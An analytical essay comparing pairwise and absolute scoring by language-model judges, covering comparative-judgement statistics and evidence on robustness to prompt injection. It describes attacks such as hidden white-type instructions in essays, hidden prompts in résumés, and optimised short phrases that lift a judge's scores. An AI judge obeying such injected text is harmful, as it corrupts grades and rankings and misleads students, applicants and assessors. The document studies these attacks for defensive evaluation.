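# Does pairwise comparison resist prompt injection better than absolute scoring?

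## Scoring texts singly or in pairs, and what prompt injection is

A judge model is a language model that assesses texts written by others. Schools use judge models to grade pupils' essays, search engineers use them to rank documents, and AI developers use them to compare the answers of competing chatbots. A judge model can work in two ways. In absolute scoring, it receives one text and returns a score on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it receives two texts and picks the one it judges better, and a statistical procedure then uses many such choices to place the texts on a scale.

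A prompt injection is an instruction placed in the material a model has to process, meant to change what the model does. For example, a student might hide a sentence in a middling essay, in white type on a white page, telling the grader to rate it highly. Under absolute scoring, the judge model reads the essay on its own against a rubric, and the injection may lead it to give a 9 to an essay worth 5 out of 10. Under pairwise comparison, the model reads the essay beside one classmate's essay at a time, and the injection has to work in each comparison. Some published experiments favour pairwise comparison and others favour single scores. There is also an argument that neither format protects against injection, because the author's own text is part of every comparison that determines its rank.

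People do try this. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) mentions researchers who hid instructions in their manuscripts to get favourable peer reviews. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports on a study of 200,000 résumés in which one in a hundred contained hidden instructions for automated screeners.

### The two formats and where they are in use

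No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, has tried both methods with a language model. It first asked the model to mark each piece on its own. According to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the marks often disagreed with the human consensus, and the organisation switched to having the model compare pieces in pairs. A later round covered about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 UK secondary schools, most of which gave 90% of the judging to AI. Educators call pairwise comparison "comparative judgement", and its use predates language models. No More Marking has run such tasks since 2017, on nearly 3 million pieces of work. Supporters say the method is more reliable than marking, but critics dispute this.

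*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats as ways to have a strong model grade chatbots. It notes that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may drift if the judge model changes, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that document ranking uses the same two methods, called pointwise and pairwise, as well as formats that show the model a longer list.

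Absolute scoring has two versions. In one, the judge model prints a number. In the other, the evaluator averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a 50% probability on both 3 and 4 gives 3.5. The weighted average shows small shifts that the printed number would hide, which helps when measuring the effect of an attack.

Pairwise comparison has a complication of its own: judge models often favour a text because of where it stands in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave three models pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. With the standard prompt GPT-4 returned the same verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is both-order averaging, in which the evaluator runs each pair twice with the positions exchanged. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, write it as

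p_ij = ½ [F(i, j) + (1 − F(j, i))]

where F(i, j) is the probability that the judge prefers the text shown first, here text i. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a win only if the same answer won in both positions and calling everything else a tie. The choice between these rules can decide a contest. An injected text that wins 90% of the time in second place but only 20% of the time in first place averages 55%, a narrow win. Under the strict rule its most likely result is a tie.

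Pairwise comparison takes more judgements than absolute scoring. For a class of 30, absolute scoring takes 30 judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 870. Organisers of large assessments therefore judge only a fraction of the possible pairs and use a model to estimate the results of the rest.

### From choices to a scale

The theory behind that step dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that the same person comparing the same two specimens does not always give the same answer. The quality a judge perceives in a specimen must therefore vary from one occasion to the next.

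Thurstone defined his scale so that these fluctuating perceptions of text i form a normal distribution. Its mean, s_i, is the text's scale value, and its standard deviation, σ_i, measures how ambiguous the text is. The judge picks whichever text seems better at that moment, so the outcome depends only on the sign of the difference between the two perceptions. Because both perceptions are normally distributed, their difference is too, with mean s_i − s_j and variance σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j, where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations.

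That general form has too many unknowns to be practical, and Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case III sets r to zero, which amounts to assuming that the quality a judge sees in one text has no influence on the quality seen in the other. Case V also gives every text the same standard deviation σ. The variance of the difference is then 2σ², and the chance that text i wins is the share of the normal curve lying above zero:

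P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j)/(√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A text one σ better than its rival wins about 76% of the time. An analyst takes the observed share of wins and solves the formula for the distance between the texts.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952, which replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

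Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning equals s_i − s_j, measured in logits. A text 1 logit below its rival has a 1/(1 + e) chance of winning, or about 27%, and a text 2 logits below has a 12% chance. On Thurstone's Case V scale, the same 27% corresponds to a gap of about 0.87σ. The two models agree closely over the middle of the range, and the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

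The analyst looks for the values of s that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Two texts don't have to be compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. Education researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate these values, as *Comparative judgement in education research* describes, and treat them like any other test score. The formula uses only the differences between values, so the zero point is arbitrary. No More Marking sets the average to zero, as its *What are scaled scores?* explains, and the values typically run from about −5 to +5, according to its *Moving beyond grades*. It converts them to a scale of roughly 300 to 700 for its national projects. Raina and colleagues didn't fit a model and instead used each text's average probability of winning as its score.

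Both models treat a judge's inconsistency as noise around a fixed value. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume a normal curve for a group of judges unless the group had "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen." An injected instruction that the judge obeys acts much like such a prejudice, because it shifts many verdicts in the same direction. Neither formula has a term for this shift, so it changes the fitted value just as a real difference in quality would.

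### What the author controls

The threat considered here is a single author who can put anything into their own text but controls nothing else. The author cannot choose the judge model, write its prompt, alter the rival texts, or influence which pairs the organiser draws or the order in which the texts appear. Raina and colleagues formalise the same situation when they ask how far one altered text rises in the ranking while the other candidates stay unchanged.

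Many published attacks assume more than this. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which attackers poison the judge's training data or quietly rewrite its rubric. It also reports experiments by Maloyan and Namiot that distinguished instructions inside a submitted text from tampering with the judge's own prompt. Tampering succeeded more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, so a success rate that includes it overstates what a student or job applicant could achieve. Yin and colleagues planted instructions in every irrelevant candidate document to see how much damage injection could do to a whole search ranking. That is a reasonable worst case for a search engine, but it is a poor guide to what happens when one essay in a class of thirty contains an injection.

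### Injected instructions, optimised phrases and style

Researchers use "manipulation of a judge model" to mean three different things, and most of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from treating them as the same.

An injected instruction is a readable command. It can work because language models are trained to follow instructions and do not reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from those in the material they are processing. Yin and colleagues tested two kinds. One replaces the judge's task with an order to pick the injected document, and the other redefines the standard of judgement so that the document meets it.

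An optimised phrase is a short string, about four words in the experiments of Raina and colleagues, that an automated search found to make a judge's verdict more favourable. It contains no command, and to a human reader it looks like stray words at the end of the text. It exploits some irregularity in how the model maps text to scores, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained to ignore embedded commands to be immune to it.

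Style distractors are the most ordinary of the three, and a writer may include them without meaning to cheat. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) defines a distractor as a feature that sways the judge although it is irrelevant to the stated criterion, and tests confident phrasing, wordiness and flattery. Zheng and colleagues had earlier padded 23 answers, adding to each a reworded copy of the list it already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues called this an attack, though the padded answers contained no instruction to the judge.

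The labels matter because results get cited under the wrong ones. Al Masoud and colleagues, for example, class the optimised phrases of Raina and colleagues as prompt injection, alongside experiments with plain commands. Raina and colleagues found comparison more robust in tests of those phrases, while Tripathi and colleagues found absolute scoring more robust in tests of style. The student with the white type is giving the judge a readable instruction, and neither experiment tested that in both formats.

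### How researchers measure resistance

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the verdict changes in the attacker's favour. Yin and colleagues first ran each comparison without an injection, then inserted one into a document that had lost, and counted a success if the judge now chose that document. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. An injected document has to beat one rival in a pair, but three in their four-document sets. With a single score, the experimenter has to decide whether any rise counts or whether the text must cross a threshold, such as a pass mark. Yin and colleagues left out absolute scoring because the attacks they were reproducing target choices among documents, so their rates cannot show whether pairwise comparison is safer than absolute scoring.

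Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests how much such decisions can matter. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules, where each attempt must be judged a success or a failure. In one set of results, a rule-based check gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36% respectively, reversing the order of the two models.

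Raina and colleagues measured an attack's success by the average rank of the attacked text among its rivals. With 16 summaries of each passage, an attack that has no effect leaves the average near 8.5, and a perfect one brings it to 1. Average rank works for both formats because both produce an ordering. However, it is a poor measure of the size of an attack's effect, since a small boost moves a text past many rivals if they are closely matched but past none if they are far apart.

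A third approach measures the change in the score, or in the share of comparisons won. Wanjura and colleagues anchored grades near the middle of a 10-point scale so that they had room to rise, then graded papers with and without an injection and reported the difference in percentage points. Changes in scores are not comparable with changes in the share of comparisons won. Raina and colleagues report both scores out of 5 and average win probabilities, and warn readers not to compare the two.

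Even within pairwise comparison, the measures diverge. Suppose an injection always adds 1 logit to a text's apparent quality. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the following results against three rivals, where the verdict goes to the text with a better than even chance of winning.

| Rival's true position | Win rate before | Win rate after | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits above | 12% | 27% | No |
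| Half a logit above | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| 3 logits below | 95% | 98% | No, the text was already winning |

The push is identical in every row, but the gain in win rate ranges from 3 to 24 percentage points. An experimenter would report a success rate of 100% for this injection after testing only closely matched pairs, but zero after testing only lopsided ones. In search rankings, a successful injection can also leave the quality of the results unharmed because, as Yin and colleagues point out, lifting one irrelevant document over another counts as a success.

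## Why pairwise judgement is held to be more reliable

The case for comparison as a defence against prompt injection starts from an older claim that people judge writing more reliably by comparing two texts than by judging one at a time. Supporters argue mainly that comparison removes differences in strictness between judges, and that the scale fitted to the comparisons combines many judgements of each text, whereas ordinary marking usually relies on one.

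### Cancelling the judge's severity

Suppose two teachers share a pile of essays. Essay A deserves 7 out of 10 and essay B deserves 6. One teacher is lenient and marks one point too high, while the other is severe and marks two points too low. If the lenient teacher marks B and the severe one marks A, then B gets 7, A gets 5, and the order is wrong. If either teacher reads both essays and picks the better one, A wins, because the teacher's strictness affects both essays equally.

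Thurstone noticed this in 1927. A judge in a generous mood may see a little more excellence than usual in one handwriting specimen, but will see a little more in the other too. He treated the effect as a correlation between the two perceptions, the r in his general formula. Bradley and Terry's *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952) proposed the logistic formula without any theory of what happens in the judge's mind. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, gave severity a term of its own. In slightly simplified notation, the quality that judge v perceives in text i is

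q_vi = s_i − F_v + e_vi

where s_i is the text's scale value, F_v is the judge's severity and e_vi is random noise. When the same judge compares texts i and j, the outcome depends on the difference:

q_vi − q_vj = s_i − s_j + (e_vi − e_vj)

The design of the pairwise task removes the judge's severity, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it or assume anything about how it varies among judges. Andrich suggested that this helps to explain why Thurstone did well by setting r to zero.

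British exam boards took up pairwise comparison in the 1990s to check whether the same grade represented the same standard at different boards, without relying on each examiner's private standard. *Paired comparison methods* (Bramley, 2007) explains that examiners had previously kept their own board's standard in mind and judged whether each script fell above, at or below it, so the results depended on how each examiner understood that standard. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) makes the same argument about marking. Mark schemes are meant to make examiners consistent, but some leniency or severity remains, and it doesn't matter when the examiner only has to say which of two pieces is better.

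A judge's severity cancels out only if it affects both texts equally. Bramley points out that judges must also share an idea of what makes a script good. Pairwise comparison corrects for a judge who is stricter than the others, but not for one who rewards vocabulary when the others reward argument.

Pairwise comparison cancels out differences in severity between judges, but this advantage matters less when one language model does all the judging. Its severity raises or lowers every score alike, which leaves the order unchanged. Cancellation still helps if an organiser uses several models, or if the supplier updates the model halfway through an assessment.

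### What one comparison is worth

In Thurstone's Case V, comparing two texts adds to the noise instead of cancelling it. The difference between two perceptions has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or about 1.41σ, compared with σ for a single mark. The judge reports only which text came out ahead, not by how much, so each comparison yields at most one bit of information. Thirty essays can be ranked in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so even an error-free judge would need at least 108 comparisons to settle on one.

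Whether comparison is more reliable than scoring depends on how much judges differ in severity. If two judges mark one essay each, the difference between their marks has a variance of 2σ² + 2ω², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in judging one essay and ω is the standard deviation of severity among judges. If one judge compares both essays, severity cancels out and the variance is only 2σ². However, when the essays are evenly matched, recording only which is better keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the statistical information in the full difference. If the noise is the same in both tasks, comparison therefore gives more information for the same amount of reading only when ω exceeds about three-quarters of σ.

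Supporters would reply that the noise differs between the two methods. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes Alastair Pollitt, the method's main advocate in British assessment. Pollitt argues that an examiner who judges an essay against a written description of a grade is in fact comparing it with other essays, remembered or imagined, which differ from one examiner to the next. In a pairwise comparison, the second essay gives every examiner the same point of reference. If this is right, σ should be smaller in comparison than in marking.

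Whatever the size of σ, a text needs many comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison that a text wins with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the information about its value, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. An even contest adds the most, which is ¼. Against equal rivals of known value, the standard error after m comparisons is therefore

1/√(m/4) = 2/√m logits

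The standard error of an item's estimated value is 1 logit after 4 comparisons with equal rivals, 0.45 after 20 and 0.2 after 100. Errors are somewhat larger in real assessments, because the analyst has to estimate the rivals' values from the same data and many pairs are unevenly matched. A rival 2 logits away adds only 42% as much information as an equal one, and a rival 3 logits away adds 18%.

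### Scale separation reliability

Researchers usually summarise the quality of a fitted scale with a statistic called scale separation reliability, the share of the observed variance that is not error:

SSR = (V − E)/V

V is the variance of the fitted values, and E is the average of their squared standard errors. A value of 0 means error could account for all the differences between texts, and a value near 1 means it accounts for almost none.

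Kimbell describes a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 28 judges compared about 350 pupils' design portfolios in pairs. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The fitted values had a standard deviation of almost 3, and the average uncertainty of a single value was about 0.67. Error therefore accounted for about (0.67/3)², or 5%, of the variance in the values, which gives a reliability of 0.95.

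The reliability statistic depends on the texts as well as the judging. If the uncertainty had still been 0.67 but the standard deviation of the fitted values had been only 1, the reliability would have been 0.55. A figure from a national sample therefore doesn't apply to one class of similar pupils. The error term also comes from the model, which assumes that every comparison is independent and follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Bramley doubts that comparisons are independent even for human judges, who are likely to remember a script when they see it again.

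### What trials with human judges found

Some published reliability figures are very high, such as the 0.97 that Whitehouse and Pollitt obtained when 23 judges compared 564 essays. A more recent trial, reported in Walland and Benton's *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (2026), allows a comparison with other methods. It used 450 English Language essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16, divided into three sets of 150 with matching distributions of marks. Fifteen experienced examiners did the judging in 2021.

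For the pairwise set, each examiner judged 100 random pairs. Walland and Benton discarded one examiner's judgements because they fitted the scale badly, which left an average of 18.67 judgements per essay. For another set, ten of the examiners used levels-only marking, a simplified form of absolute scoring. They gave each essay a level for content and a level for technical accuracy, but no exact mark within the level, and five examiners marked each essay. For the remaining set, examiners sorted packs of ten essays into order. Walland and Benton then recalculated the results with fewer judgements per essay, and correlated the scores with the pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

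| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detailed marking | 1 | 149 | 0.61 to 0.73 (from earlier research) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels-only marking | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
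| Pairwise comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

At four judgements per essay, the pairwise scale was mostly noise. With enough judgements, pairwise comparison did better than ordinary marking, and its advantage in predicting the other essay was statistically significant, but it took almost four times as long. Having three examiners each assign levels gave nearly the same reliability as pairwise comparison in about the time that ordinary marking takes.

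Walland and Benton warn that the methods' reliabilities are not strictly comparable, since they come from different formulas and scales. The differences in correlation between pairwise comparison and levels-only marking were also not statistically significant. Still, the trial supports the explanation, which Walland and Benton take from earlier work at Cambridge, that comparative judgement owes much of its success to using several judges' overall impressions. An organiser can get that benefit from absolute scoring by having several people score each text.

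### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Whitehouse and Pollitt's reliability of 0.97 came from adaptive pairing, in which software re-estimates the texts' values after each round and then pairs texts with similar values. Close pairs give more information, so the method should need fewer judgements. In the Goldsmiths project, the software aimed for pairs in which one portfolio had 2 to 1 odds of winning, which give about 90% as much information as evenly matched pairs.

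Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic, with values above 0.8 from random data. If coin tosses decided every comparison, for example, about one text in sixteen would win all of its first four rounds, and about one in sixteen would lose all four. Software that pairs texts with similar records would then rarely match the lucky texts against the unlucky ones, so few later results would contradict the gap between them. The fitted values would stay spread out, and the reliability formula would count that spread as real variation in quality.

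Kimbell reports that the company behind the Goldsmiths software met a similar problem with real essays when it had two panels judge the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reliability statistic was 0.95, which implies that the panels' scales should have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was 0.64. In two studies of mathematics assessment with the same software, the correlations between panels were 0.86 and 0.87, closer to the reliability statistic of about 0.9.

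Kimbell, who defends adaptive judging, accepts that the inflation was real. Rangel-Smith and Lynch, from the software team, recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits between paired texts and at least 12 to 15 rounds of judging, on the basis of their simulations. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 logits and 15 rounds would remove the bias, but asked whether adaptive pairing was then worth the trouble. The arithmetic supports his doubt, because a pair 1.5 logits apart provides only about 60% of the information of an even pair. If the texts have a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs provide about 50% on average, with no risk of inflation.

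Even with random pairing, the reported reliability may not be dependable if each text is compared too few times. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma tested the statistic in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), using simulated data in which they knew each text's true value. They recommend at least 41 comparisons per text before relying on it, whereas an earlier guideline was 12. They chose 41 for a difficult case, a small set of texts of similar quality, so larger assessments may need fewer. They also note that the statistic can be too high when judges hold different ideas of quality, which might explain some of the disagreement between the two International Baccalaureate panels.

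### How well model judges agree with people

No More Marking reports the largest use of model judges in schools. Its *Rapid, Reliable Essay Marking with AI-Enhanced Comparative Judgement* reports 82% to 83% agreement between its AI and human decisions. An essay can have up to 18 AI comparisons and 2 human ones. Even if all 20 were against essays of equal, known quality, the standard error of its score would be 0.45 logits.

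No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports 80% to 85% agreement between teachers and AI judges in the company's first four national assessments with AI judges. Once the AI's comparisons have produced a scale, teachers judge some of the pairs, and the company counts how often the essay a teacher prefers also has the higher scaled score. The percentage therefore compares one human choice with the combined result of many AI choices, not with a single AI verdict.

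Even a scale that put every essay in its correct place would not reach 100% on this measure, because teachers' choices are noisy too. If those choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the pairs are random and the essays' true values have a standard deviation of 2 logits, such a scale would match about 83% of the choices. With a standard deviation of 1.26 logits, which Crompvoets and colleagues treat as realistic for school writing, this ceiling falls to 76%, and with 3 logits it rises to 88%. The company's figure could therefore be close to the ceiling or noticeably below it, depending on how varied the essays were.

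No More Marking also reviewed the largest disagreements, about one judgement in a thousand, and asked the schools to check them. It concluded that the human judge was wrong in every case. The company sells the service, so the finding would be more convincing if independent reviewers confirmed it without knowing which verdict was the AI's.

The company's evidence on absolute scoring is less precise. The early trials that led it to switch formats compared single AI marks with an average of many teachers. It later compared a pool of AI choices with individual teachers, so the results are not a controlled test of the two formats. Some of the improvement may have come from pooling, as in the Cambridge trial, and an organiser could pool absolute scores too by averaging several AI marks.

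Zheng and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts can also change with the order of the texts, a weakness that single scores avoid. In the notation above, a preference for whichever text comes first adds a constant c to the difference s_i − s_j. Unlike severity, this constant doesn't cancel, because it favours one position over the other. Swapping the texts reverses its sign, so judging each pair in both orders largely balances it out. Random ordering turns it into extra noise.

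High reliability also means less when one model does the judging. In a human panel, different people read the same essay, and their quirks partly average out. A single model may misread an essay in the same way in all 18 comparisons. The formula counts that repeated error as part of the essay's true value, so the reliability statistic mostly measures how consistent the model is.

### Consistency and bias

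These results concern random error and differences in severity. Reliability measures how closely a second round of similar judging would reproduce the scale, so it can be high even when the judges are consistently wrong. Walland and Benton mention a concern that pairwise judges may respond partly to handwriting. If every examiner in a panel favoured neat handwriting, they would agree more often, and the reliability statistic could rise.

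An injected instruction that works every time is a bias of this kind, attached to one text. Suppose it adds a constant b to the quality that the judge perceives in text i. The comparison with text j becomes

q_vi − q_vj = s_i + b − s_j + (e_vi − e_vj)

Severity cancels because it affects both texts, but b affects only one of them and remains. Andrich described the human equivalent, in which a judge particularly likes one object, such as a taste, and this affects all of that object's comparisons. He thought this less likely with the questionnaire statements he was scaling, and said researchers could check for it.

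In a panel of fifteen teachers, one teacher's liking for an essay would affect only a few of its comparisons. A model judge that obeys an injected instruction has the same bias in every comparison it makes. More comparisons reduce the noise but not this bias. With evenly matched rivals, the standard error falls from 0.45 logits after 20 comparisons to 0.2 after 100, while a bias of 1 logit does not change.

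## The case that comparison resists manipulation better

Injected text adds a bias b to every comparison, but b may be smaller there than in a single score. If a phrase adds a full point to an essay scored alone but barely helps it against a rival essay, pairwise comparison offers some protection even though the bias doesn't cancel out. The evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment, which Raina and colleagues published in November 2024. They attacked the same judge model in both formats, and the attacks were far less effective against comparison. Their models date from 2022 and 2023 and are now several generations old.

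### How the experiment worked

Raina and colleagues used two collections of machine-written texts that people had already rated. SummEval contains 100 passages with 16 summaries of each, rated for coherence, consistency with the passage, fluency and relevance. TopicalChat contains 60 dialogues with six possible replies to each, rated for coherence, continuity, engagingness and naturalness. In both, overall quality is the average of the four ratings.

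They directly attacked one judge, Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. They searched for phrases that would work on any text, using a fifth of the passages and dialogues and only two of the competing texts for each, or 40 summaries and 24 replies in total. They searched separately for each format, so the pairwise phrases were the ones that had done best in comparisons.

They then added a phrase to one text at a time in the other 80 passages and 48 dialogues and recorded that text's new rank. They used probability-weighted averages for absolute scoring and judged every pair in both orders for pairwise comparison.

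### What they found

The table gives their results for four-word phrases. The last column converts the average rank into the share of the other texts that the altered text outranked, which is (N − rank)/(N − 1) for N competing texts. Without an attack, the share is 50%.

| Texts and criterion | Format | Score or win rate | Average rank | Rivals outranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | Absolute | 3.73 to 4.74 | 8.50 to 1.03 | 99.8% |
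| Summaries, overall quality | Pairwise | 50.0% to 51.3% | 8.50 to 7.96 | 54% |
| Summaries, consistency | Absolute | 3.88 to 4.35 | 8.50 to 1.71 | 95% |
| Summaries, consistency | Pairwise | 50.0% to 57.1% | 8.50 to 6.32 | 65% |
| Replies, overall quality | Absolute | 2.93 to 4.63 | 3.50 to 1.07 | 99% |
| Replies, overall quality | Pairwise | 50.0% to 53.9% | 3.50 to 3.16 | 57% |
| Replies, continuity | Absolute | 3.02 to 4.32 | 3.50 to 1.86 | 83% |
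| Replies, continuity | Pairwise | 50.0% to 54.1% | 3.50 to 3.12 | 58% |

Four added words put almost any summary in first place for overall quality under absolute scoring, while the same kind of attack gained about half a place among 16 under pairwise comparison. The strongest pairwise phrase, for consistency, gained about two places.

The absolute scores for continuity listed under Flan-T5-XL probably belong to GPT-3.5. Raina and colleagues report identical numbers for both models, and each reply's average fits a multiple of 1/48, as expected from whole-number scores on 48 dialogues. GPT-3.5 gave whole-number scores, while Flan-T5-XL's were weighted averages. The other three contrasts don't depend on these figures.

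The four-word results also slightly understate the pairwise attack. On overall summary quality, the three-word phrase did better than the four-word one, with a win rate of 54.5% and an average rank of 6.97. The two-word phrase lowered the win rate to 46.5%. An attacker who could test the phrases would choose the three-word version, but even that was far less effective than the phrases used against absolute scoring.

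### Two explanations and a test

Raina and colleagues first suggest that an attack phrase used against pairwise comparison has to work whatever the other text is, because the model weighs the two texts against each other. Under absolute scoring, an attacker only needs to find an unusual kind of input that the model wrongly associates with high scores.

Their results give limited support to the idea that unfamiliar rivals were the main obstacle. If they were, the phrases should have worked better in familiar pairs, where both texts came from the two summarising systems used in the search. On consistency, the phrase added 6.6 percentage points to the win rate in familiar pairs and 6.9 in unfamiliar ones, where neither summary came from those systems. On overall quality, it added nothing in familiar pairs and 1.3 points in unfamiliar ones. The dialogues did show the expected difference on overall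 quality, with gains of 5.2 points in familiar pairs and 3.3 in unfamiliar ones. This isn't a complete test, because the passages and dialogues were new in every case.

Their other explanation concerns averaging over both orders of the texts. The judge answers "A" to choose the text shown first and "B" to choose the text shown second. To help its text in both orders, a phrase must make "A" more likely when the text comes first and less likely when it comes second. A phrase that always pushes the judge towards the same letter helps its text in one order and hurts it in the other, so the effects cancel out. Absolute scoring has no such conflict because the phrase always has to push towards the top score.

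Raina and colleagues tested this by fixing the position of the altered text and searching for new phrases. Flan-T5-XL favoured the second summary, so a summary in first position won only 41.5% of its comparisons before any attack. A one-word phrase raised that to 50.0% and improved the average rank from 8.50 to 6.17. In second position, a one-word phrase lowered the win rate, but a four-word phrase raised it from 58.5% to 62.6% and brought the average rank to 7.06.

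If conflicting demands were the main protection, fixing the position should have brought the rank close to the 1.03 seen under absolute scoring. The best rank with a fixed position was less than one place better than the 6.97 the three-word phrase had achieved in both orders. Raina and colleagues concluded that fixing the position weakened resistance only slightly, if at all, and that some other feature of comparison, which they did not identify, probably mattered more.

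Because the result is unexplained, it is harder to apply elsewhere. The protection would probably carry over to other models and attacks if it came from the structure of the task, but it might not if it came from some peculiarity of Flan-T5-XL.

### Phrases are not instructions

Neither explanation applies in the same way to a readable instruction, such as the student's hidden sentence. An instruction can refer to the text that contains it, so its meaning stays the same whether that text comes first or second. It also doesn't need to suit a particular rival if it makes the judge ignore the rivals. Comparison could therefore resist optimised phrases well but give little protection against an instruction that the judge follows.

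### One model under direct attack

The pairwise results rest mainly on Flan-T5-XL, the only model on which Raina and colleagues searched for phrases to attack pairwise comparison. They then tried those phrases on Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, and saw at most a mild effect. That is weak evidence about the two larger models, because the phrases had barely worked on Flan-T5-XL itself. A direct search on Llama 2 succeeded under absolute scoring, but they ran no matching search for pairwise comparison. Cost kept them from running GPT-3.5, their largest judge, in pairwise mode.

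Flan-T5-XL is also the only encoder-decoder model among the four judges. It processes the whole input with one network and writes its answer with another, whereas the other three use a single network for both. Yin and colleagues later found encoder-decoder models unusually resistant to injected instructions.

The phrases for attacking absolute scoring often failed on other models too. The table shows the results when Raina and colleagues tried the four-word phrases for overall quality on those models.

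| Judge | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: average rank | Replies: mean score | Replies: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.74 to 4.44 | 8.50 to 2.30 | 2.32 to 3.09 | 3.50 to 1.09 |
| Mistral | 1.92 to 1.83 | 8.50 to 10.46 | 1.57 to 1.61 | 3.50 to 2.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 to 3.52 | 8.50 to 9.48 | 2.57 to 2.36 | 3.50 to 3.79 |

The phrases raised scores on Llama 2 but lowered them on GPT-3.5 in both collections. Shorter versions sometimes did better, and a three-word phrase raised GPT-3.5's mean score for replies from 2.57 to 3.61. Continuity was the easiest criterion to attack, with a single word raising GPT-3.5's mean from 3.02 to 4.85. These results are too uneven to support Al Masoud and colleagues' description of the phrases as reliably inflating scores on large judges. An attacker who couldn't test a phrase on the actual judge would have risked lowering their own score.

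The search was also fairly weak. Raina and colleagues tried to refine the phrases with a second method, which barely changed the pairwise rank for summaries (from 7.96 to 7.88) and made the successful absolute phrase worse (from 1.03 to 2.42). Because the method weakened even a phrase that worked, its failure in comparisons is little evidence of what a stronger attacker could do. Al Masoud and colleagues cite later work by Shi and colleagues in which optimised injections succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts.

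### Bunched scores and a poor absolute judge

Flan-T5-XL gave nearly all the summaries similar scores, so a small increase could raise a summary's rank by many places. Before the attack, the average scores of the 16 summarising systems for overall quality ranged only from 3.61 to 3.79. On consistency, a one-word phrase raised the mean score by only 0.25 points, from 3.88 to 4.13, but improved the average rank from 8.50 to 3.51.

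Newer judges still often bunch their scores. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models form hypotheses, scored the same submissions singly and in pairs. The models' average scores differed by less than one point on a 5-point scale, and in scientific subjects 95% to 98% of the scores were 4 or higher. Comparisons separated the models more clearly. When scores are bunched near the top, an attacker can raise a submission's score only slightly, but even a small increase can move it up many places in the ranking.

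Still, bunched scores don't explain the whole contrast. The phrase for the overall quality of summaries added 1.01 points, a quarter of the range from 1 to 5, and the phrase for replies added 1.70. Increases that large would lift many texts above a pass mark, however close together the other texts' scores were.

Flan-T5-XL was also much worse at scoring than at comparing. Its rankings of summaries by overall quality correlated at 0.55 with human ratings under pairwise comparison but only 0.25 under absolute scoring. If a judge's scores barely depend on quality, an irrelevant phrase can more easily change them. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect how well this model did each task rather than the formats themselves.

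Raina and colleagues partly allowed for this by including consistency and continuity, on which the model performed more similarly in the two formats. For consistency, the correlations were 0.47 under comparison and 0.38 under scoring. The gap in resistance was smaller than for overall quality but still large, with average ranks after the attack of 6.32 under comparison and 1.71 under scoring.

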